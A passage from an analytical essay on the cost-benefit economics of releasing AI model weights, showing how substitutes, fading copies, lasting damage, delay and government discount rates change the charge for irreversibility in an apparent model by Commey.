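Substitutes limit how long the loss of control matters, so they should reduce the charge for it. Suppose that being unable to withdraw a model costs x units a year until somebody publishes an adequate substitute, and nothing afterwards. Let s now stand for the yearly rate at which a substitute arrives, instead of a probability. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−st), and the discount factor is e^(−ρt), so the charge is

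∫₀^∞ x·e^(−ρt)·e^(−st) dt = x/(ρ + s)

The substitution rate works like an addition to the discount rate. At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent, the charge falls quickly as substitutes become more frequent.

| Average wait for a substitute | s | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute ever arrives | 0 | 2.86x |
| 1.05 years | 0.95 | 0.77x |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 0.48x |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.43x |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.30x |

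The baseline charge of 0.38 on safeguarded weights is equivalent to a loss of 0.133 a year for ever. If that loss ended when a substitute arrived, and the average wait for one were six months (a rate of 2 a year), the charge would fall by 85 per cent, to 0.057. A six-month wait is within AISI's range for hacking. To justify a charge of 0.38 with that wait, the loss would have to be 0.89 a year, nearly four times the opportunistic misuse that Commey expects from safeguarded weights.

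An analyst who makes this adjustment has to apply it to every term. In the baseline, safeguarded release brings 0.26 more benefits a year than controlled access and 0.21 more opportunistic misuse. If a public substitute would bring the same benefits and misuse, the present value of the extra benefits falls from 0.74 to 0.11, and that of the extra misuse falls from 0.60 to 0.09. An unadjusted charge of 0.38 would then be much larger than either. It would be just as wrong to adjust the charge but treat the extra misuse as permanent.

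The charge depends heavily on how adequate the substitute is. If the substitute gives attackers only half of what the original would have given them, half of the yearly loss continues after it arrives. The charge at s = 2 is then 1.64x, almost four times as large as with a full substitute. A model that matches another on 70 hacking tasks may be a poor substitute for it in designing a pathogen, so a lab should use a separate rate for each danger it is worried about.

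### When any one of many can release

A substitute becomes available as soon as any one developer publishes an equivalent model. Suppose that five developers have equivalent models and that each, if free to do so, would publish at a rate of 0.5 a year. If only one holds back, the other four have a combined rate of 2, so its restraint preserves 0.43x. Restraint would preserve 1.18x if only one other developer were free to publish, and the full 2.86x if all five held back, so the last developer to agree adds far more value than the first.

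The case for waiting is even easier to overturn in the two-period example. If decisive evidence is certain to arrive, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a substitute is below one in six. The lab should therefore wait if one competitor has a 10 per cent chance of publishing, but publish at once if there are two such competitors, because their combined chance is 19 per cent.

That conclusion assumes that competitors ignore the evidence. A competitor's release of a substitute affects the value of waiting only if the model is dangerous, because a lab that learns its model is harmless will publish it anyway. If the lab shares evidence of danger and competitors believe it, they may hold back. Suppose that competitors have a 30 per cent chance of publishing overall, but only a 10 per cent chance once they know that such a model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 14.8, which is more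 than immediate release is worth. The lab loses this advantage if it keeps its evidence secret.

The right charge also depends on who is deciding. A lab acting alone should use the rate at which everyone else would publish. A government that can bind every developer in its territory should count only foreign developers, so it should use a higher charge for the same model. Lifland reasons similarly about AI development. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and that this probably requires an international agreement.

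## How discounting weighs a one-time loss against continuing harm

Suppose a hostile state already has an AI model as good as the one a lab is withholding. Publishing the weights gives that state nothing new, and Commey can then compare safeguarded release with controlled access in one line:

W(release) − W(control) = (Δb + Δh_D − Δm)/ρ − ΔI

Here Δb is the extra benefit a year from release, Δh_D is the yearly harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, Δm is the extra opportunistic misuse a year, and ΔI is the extra one-time charge for irreversibility. Multiplying through by the discount rate ρ gives the break-even condition, under which release is better if

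Δb + Δh_D − Δm > ρ·ΔI

The left side is the net gain per year, and the right side is the permanent yearly loss worth as much as the charge.

At Commey's baseline values, release has a net gain of about 0.049 a year before counting any help to defenders. The charge of 0.38 is equivalent to a loss of 0.133 a year, so in the earlier comparison defenders had to prevent at least 0.084 units of harm a year to make up the difference. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the same charge is equivalent to a loss of only 0.011 a year, so release passes the test even if defenders prevent no harm.

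A planner who discounts at 35 per cent gives a harm in year twenty about a thousandth of the weight of a harm today, while one who discounts at 3 per cent gives it more than half. Oddly, the second planner cares far more about the future but gives irreversibility less than a tenth as much weight relative to the yearly flows. Lowering the discount rate out of concern about permanent losses would therefore make release look better.

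### Recomputing the charge

The result is correct for a loss that happens all at once. If publishing the weights caused a loss of 0.38 units on the first day and none afterwards, a patient planner should be more willing to accept that loss for a permanent gain, just as a patient household is more willing to pay for insulation.

Most people who worry about copied weights have a continuing loss in mind. If the charge represents a permanent loss of x units a year, its value is x/ρ, and the analyst must recompute it whenever the discount rate changes. If the copies lose importance at a rate of k a year, the charge is x/(ρ + k), as in the earlier adjustment for substitutes. Copies may also lose importance because defenders repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit, or because the software needed to run it falls out of use. A k of 0.5 means copies matter for two years on average.

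The table starts from a loss of 0.133 a year, the yearly equivalent of Commey's baseline charge. The 3 per cent rate and the fading rate of 0.5 are illustrative and do not come from Commey's paper.

| Discount rate | Charge if the loss never fades (k = 0) | Charge if copies fade (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 3% | 4.43 | 0.25 |

A planner who lowers the discount rate from 35 to 3 per cent should therefore count a permanent loss almost twelve times as heavily. Putting x/ρ into the break-even condition cancels the discount rate, so the rate does not affect a choice between a permanent gain and a permanent loss. Release is better if its net gain is more than x a year.

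If the loss fades and the gains do not, a lower discount rate favours release. The net gain then has to exceed ρx/(ρ + k), which is 0.055 a year at a discount rate of 35 per cent and 0.008 at 3 per cent. This time the lower threshold is justified, because a patient planner should accept a few bad years in return for benefits that last. But the benefits of an AI model also fade as better models replace it. If benefits, misuse and the loss from irreversibility all fade at the same rate, the discount rate again cancels out.

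### When the copies fade but the damage lasts

Copies that matter for only two years can still do damage that lasts much longer. Suppose that, while the copies matter, they carry a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, and that the disaster would cost 10 units a year for ever. With a probability of p = 0.01 a year and a permanent loss of y = 10, the charge is

I = p/(p + k + ρ) × y/ρ

The first fraction is the chance that the disaster happens before the copies stop mattering, with later disasters discounted. The second is the present value of the damage, measured from when the disaster begins. When k is 0.5, lowering the discount rate from 35 per cent to 3 per cent raises the charge from 0.33 to 6.17, an almost nineteenfold increase. For harm that ends when the copies stop mattering, the same change raises the charge only from 0.16 to 0.25.

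An analyst therefore needs to know how long the damage lasts as well as how long the copies matter. The formula for fading losses applies to stolen money and an afternoon's disruption, while the formula for lasting damage applies to deaths and the destruction of an institution that nobody can rebuild. Lasting damage should not be counted as a small loss just because the copies were dangerous only for a short time.

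### A loss that grows as the discount rate falls

The discount rate has the opposite effect in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of when to adopt a risky technology. They treat the loss to a sector that cannot give up the technology after a disaster as a stream of yearly losses rather than a fixed charge, so the loss grows when the discount rate falls.

In the earlier worked case, the new technology gained 0.2 units a year, its damage grew at 3 per cent a year, and a stuck sector lost 65 units at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation at other discount rates. The last column shows the highest probability of a sector getting stuck at which the planner should still use the new technology.

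| Discount rate | Present value of a stuck sector's loss | Adopt now if the chance of getting stuck is below |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 | Any value |
| 5% | 65 | 31% |
| 4% | 113 | 18% |
| 3.5% | 200 | 10% |
| 3.1% | 848 | 2% |

At a discount rate of 35 per cent, the planner can ignore irreversibility. The damage grows at 3 per cent, so as the discount rate falls towards that figure, the discounted loss increases without limit and almost any chance of irreversible damage is too high.

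Acemoglu and Lensman prove a matching result: for a fixed discount rate, adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate rises towards the discount rate. They explain that most of the benefits then lie in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years gives up very little, while a disaster in a sector that cannot reverse its adoption does enormous damage. Both effects are stronger for a more patient planner.

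Their illustration comes close to this limit. They use a discount rate of 4 per cent and, in the faster of two cases, assume the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year. With a gap of 0.2 percentage points, each unit of initial yearly damage has a present value of 500 units. In the slower case, with growth of 2.6 per cent, the present value is about 71 units.

A discount rate equal to or below the growth rate makes the sum infinite, and Acemoglu and Lensman rule this out by assumption. To use a government's rate of 3 per cent in the worked case, an analyst would have to decide when the damage stops growing or when to stop counting. Stopping after 125 years, the limit the British government has used since 2018, gives a loss of about 146 units. This total depends heavily on the cut-off, because each extra year adds 0.8 units of damage, however distant the year is.

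### What a delay saves

Discounting also affects how much a lab gains by publishing later. If the lab postpones publication by τ years, Commey multiplies the charge I by e^(−ρτ), which reduces it by I × (1 − e^(−ρτ)). For the baseline defender-first window of 1.72 years, the reduction is 0.172, almost four times the window's total advantage of 0.045 over immediate safeguarded release.

The following breakdown, calculated from Commey's formulas, shows where that lead comes from. The rows are rounded.

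| Effect of waiting 1.72 years | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Benefits that people miss | −0.220 |
| Opportunistic misuse avoided | +0.272 |
| Extra harm from the gap between attackers and defenders | −0.008 |
| Fixed penalty for delay (0.10 a year) | −0.172 |
| Smaller charge for irreversibility | +0.172 |
| Total | +0.045 |

The window is meant to give defenders a head start, but it slightly increases the harm from the gap between attackers and defenders, because only some defenders have the model during that time. It does reduce misuse and the charge. The smaller charge happens to offset the penalty for delay almost exactly.

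Whether that saving is real depends on what the charge represents. It is real if publication starts a loss of 0.133 a year, because a lab that waits 1.72 years spares people that loss for 1.72 years. Discounted at 35 per cent, this benefit is worth 0.172, the same as in the table.

Suppose instead that publication causes a single loss of the same size whenever it happens, such as an attack that someone will carry out as soon as the weights are public. Waiting then means that the same number of people suffer 1.72 years later, and the 0.172 comes entirely from giving less weight to later suffering. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the postponement is worth only 0.019.

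Waiting can also save more than Commey's formula implies. If copies matter less over time, whether or not the lab has published, a lab that waits also avoids the period when they would have mattered most. With a fading rate of 0.5 and the same charge of 0.38 for immediate release, a delay of 1.72 years saves 0.292. But the loss may grow while the lab waits, perhaps because more hospitals and banks come to depend on software that the model can attack. If the loss grows at the discount rate, delay saves nothing.

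The benefits of release can also grow or shrink during a delay. In *Mining with Environmental Risk*, Costello and Kolstad (2015) tell a fable about a gold deposit that would bring 50 billion in profit, with a 1 per cent chance of 51 billion in environmental damage. An ordinary comparison of expected values clearly favours mining at once. The wisest of the king's advisers still recommends delay, because the value of a mineral left in the ground tends to rise at the discount rate, a classic result in resource economics. Waiting gives up little or none of the gold's present value, so even a small chance of learning something useful makes it worthwhile.

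Costello and Kolstad stress that this does not hold for most projects, and it certainly doesn't hold for model weights. Gold will still be scarce in ten years, but a model that is among the best today may be ordinary within one. People who get it late miss the months when it is most useful. Delaying publication therefore reduces its benefits, so the case for delay has to rest on the losses avoided or the lessons learned.

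### The baseline at a lower discount rate

At any single discount rate, a one-time loss and a continuing loss with the same present value give the same saving from delay. The savings differ only when the rate changes, and Commey never changes it, using 35 per cent in all three scans. Commey acknowledges that holding the rate fixed leaves the account of uncertainty incomplete.

The paper's formulas can be used to calculate the outcome at a 3 per cent discount rate, with every other baseline value unchanged. The last two columns below are not Commey's results.

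| | 35%, charge of 0.38 | 3%, charge kept at 0.38 | 3%, charge recomputed as 4.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best length of defender-first window | 1.72 years | None | 2 years (the maximum) |
| Its lead over immediate safeguarded release | 0.045 | None | 0.136 |
| Lead of immediate safeguarded release over controlled access | 0.35 | 5.85 | 1.79 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an analyst who keeps the charge at 0.38 would tell the lab to publish at once. An analyst who uses the same yearly benefits and harms but treats the charge as a lasting loss would recommend the longest delay in the model. The first analyst would not advise waiting at any discount rate below about 22 per cent.

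The choice between publishing and permanently withholding also depends on whether the analyst treats the charge as a one-time loss or a yearly one. At a discount rate of 35 per cent, controlled access overtakes immediate safeguarded release at a one-time charge of 0.73, equivalent to 0.255 a year. At 3 per cent, the threshold is 6.23, or 0.187 a year. A lower discount rate therefore makes withholding look much harder to justify to an analyst who uses one-time charges, but somewhat easier to one who uses yearly losses. The yearly threshold falls because release does much of its good in the first few years, when attackers may have a substitute before defenders do.

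Rerunning the scans at a discount rate of 3 per cent without widening the range of charges would rule out any large permanent loss from the start. The highest charge on safeguarded weights in the widest scan is 0.90, which is equivalent to a substantial 0.315 a year at 35 per cent but only 0.027 a year at 3 per cent. The lower figure is about a ninth of the opportunistic misuse that Commey expects from safeguarded weights.

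### The rates that governments use

A discount rate of 35 per cent is far above any rate governments use for public decisions. In Britain, the Treasury sets the rate in the Green Book, its guidance for officials on comparing costs and benefits. The government cut the main rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in the autumn 2026 Budget, according to the University of York (2026). One of the university's professors co-led the review behind the change.

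In the United States, the main guidance on regulation is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A 2023 revision replaced the older discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent with a single rate of 2 per cent. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, restoring the older rates. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental policy, argues that the lower rate had wide support among experts and treated future generations more fairly. OMB also publishes annually updated rates, but its notice *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

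Even the higher American rate, 7 per cent, is a fifth of Commey's. A lasting loss of 0.133 a year is worth 1.90 at 7 per cent, 4.43 at 3 per cent and 6.65 at the abandoned 2 per cent. All three rates are well below 22 per cent, so a charge fixed at 0.38 would not justify waiting in the baseline at any of them.

The British *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in welfare economics, to explain what a government's discount rate is supposed to measure. (Mark Freeman is not the Freeman who criticised quasi-option value.) The rule adds together two reasons for giving later benefits less weight. First, people may simply prefer to have things sooner, for which the review allows 0.5 per cent a year. Second, if people will be richer in future, an extra pound will matter less to them. For this, the review takes the 1.5 per cent a year by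 which it expects consumption per person to grow and multiplies it by 1.25, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

These two parts add up to 2.375 per cent. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points because a rare economic disaster might leave future people poorer and make savings more valuable to them, which gives 1.875 per cent. After comparing this with market interest rates, a survey and other countries' guidance, they round it up to 2 per cent. They then add 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical public project, which gives 3 per cent, far below 35 per cent.

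One could defend Commey's 35 per cent discount rate as the sum of a social discount rate of about 3 per cent and a rate of about 32 per cent at which AI models go out of date. A release would then matter for about three years on average, which is plausible. Commey's analysis assumes constant flows that never end, so at a discount rate of 3 per cent, half of their value would come more than 23 years after release, and few people would predict how an AI model published today will be misused in 2050.

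This defence makes the loss from irreversibility go out of date as well. A charge of 0.38 would then represent a loss that starts at 0.133 a year and shrinks by about 27 per cent each year, but a death or a lasting loss of human control does not shrink this way. An analyst who read the rate this way and also reduced the charge to account for the arrival of substitutes would count part of the fading twice. Freeman and Groom avoid this problem by recommending that the discount rate cover only time and risk, and that analysts put obsolescence into the estimates of benefits and costs, where each item can fade at its own speed.

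They also think that real options methods, which estimate the value of being able to decide later, handle irreversibility better than standard discounting does. For a release of model weights, this means the analyst should estimate the loss and the lost choices directly, then discount them at the same rate as similar effects, without adjusting ρ for irreversibility.

Freeman and Groom recommend that departments use one rate for a given date and level of risk and stop testing how results change with other rates. That is reasonable for a government that has settled its rate after a long review. An assumed rate of 35 per cent has no such support, so anyone using Commey's model should vary it and state each time whether the charge changes. Freeman and Groom would replace the standard rate with a detailed welfare analysis for the largest projects, which might change the growth of the whole economy.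 Publishing the weights of a very powerful model might well qualify.

### Rates that depend on risk and distance

Preventing a catastrophe may justify a discount rate even lower than 3 per cent. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5 per cent for projects that work like insurance for all of society, because such projects help most when everything else is going badly. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Withholding a model that could help someone make a pathogen is insurance of the same kind. At 1.5 per cent, a lasting loss of 0.133 a year has a present value of 8.87, twice its value at 3 per cent.

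The lower rate would apply to only some effects of a release. Ordinary fraud does not become much more common in a national emergency, and the benefits of a coding assistant probably rise and fall with the economy. An analyst could therefore discount only the catastrophic losses at 1.5 per cent and the rest at 3 per cent. Freeman and Groom want to keep such exceptions rare and would require the Treasury's consent for each one.

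Many economists also favour rates that decline with time, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A unit of harm in a hundred years has a weight of 0.368 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, an average of 0.187. A single rate of 3 per cent would give it a weight of only 0.050. The constant rate that matches the average weight is about 2.8 per cent for harm in ten years, but 1.7 per cent for harm in a hundred. It falls because the weight at 5 per cent shrinks to almost nothing over long periods, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per cent case.

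Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003. Under the old schedule, HM Treasury used 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Freeman and Groom recommend 3, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent over the same periods, with no standard rate beyond 125 years. They found that past fluctuations in British consumption were too mild to justify much of a decline. The possibility that growth will fall permanently justifies a larger one, and many of their survey respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century.

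For copied weights, the decline in the discount rate matters less than the starting rate. A loss of 0.133 a year that never ends has a present value of 4.43 at a constant 3 per cent and about 4.87 under the recommended schedule, if the schedule's last rate continues for ever. If the copies lose importance at a rate of 0.5 a year, the schedule makes no visible difference, because almost none of the loss remains by year thirty. Declining rates matter mainly for extinction, permanent loss of control and other harms that would still affect people in a century.

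A low discount rate still leaves open what people today owe to later generations. The British government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* (2013) had special rules for effects beyond fifty years that involve very large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. Under those rules, officials also tested the result without the 0.5 per cent included in the rate for simple impatience. Freeman and Groom would drop that test and have officials publish the undiscounted effects year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A lab could publish the same figures for a release, so that readers could see whether the present value is small only because a large loss in the distant future has been discounted.

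### When the thing preserved becomes more valuable

Discounting shrinks a future loss, but the thing lost may meanwhile become more valuable. The economist John Krutilla argued in the 1960s that this was happening to wild places. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) applied his argument to a proposed hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States.

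The benefit of a dam is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. That saving shrinks every year, because the dam keeps the technology it was built with while newer power stations get cheaper to run. The benefit of leaving the canyon undammed grows, because more people want to visit it, they have more money and leisure, and nobody can make another canyon.

Fisher and colleagues calculated how much the canyon would have to be worth in its first year for preservation to match the dam over the whole period. With a discount rate of 9 per cent and mid-range assumptions about growth, the required value was about $80,000. They estimated the actual first-year value at $895,000, almost half of it from fishing. A conventional analysis would have compared that $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and approved the dam. Once they allowed for growth in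 the canyon's value and decline in the dam's benefits, the canyon's first-year value was about eleven times the amount required.

They did not need a low discount rate to reach this result. The canyon needed a first-year value of about $70,000 at 8 per cent and about $81,000 at 10 per cent. A lower rate raises the value of both the dam and the canyon, so the trends in the two sets of benefits mattered much more than the choice of rate. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, how fast scarce forest gains value was one of the questions that mattered more than learning in the Costa Rican forest study mentioned earlier.

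In official practice, Freeman and Groom would let the value of natural environments grow with incomes by default, and they regard growth of about 2 per cent a year as an acceptable starting point for the value of health. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the weight on a harm to health then falls by only about 1 per cent a year. If the 0.133 in Commey's baseline consisted of deaths and injuries that continued for ever, the charge would be 0.133/(0.03 − 0.02) = 13.3, three times its value without growth. At a discount rate of 35 per cent, the same growth would raise the charge only from 0.38 to 0.40.

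Krutilla's argument applies to only some of the losses from copied weights. A model, unlike a canyon, can be replaced by a close substitute from another developer, often within months, so a lab's control over who can use it loses value with time, as do the benefits of publishing it. Nobody can manufacture a substitute for the lives and institutions that somebody might destroy with the copies, and people will probably value these more as incomes rise. An analyst should therefore count the lost control as a smaller loss over time and any lasting damage as a larger one, even when both follow from the same release.
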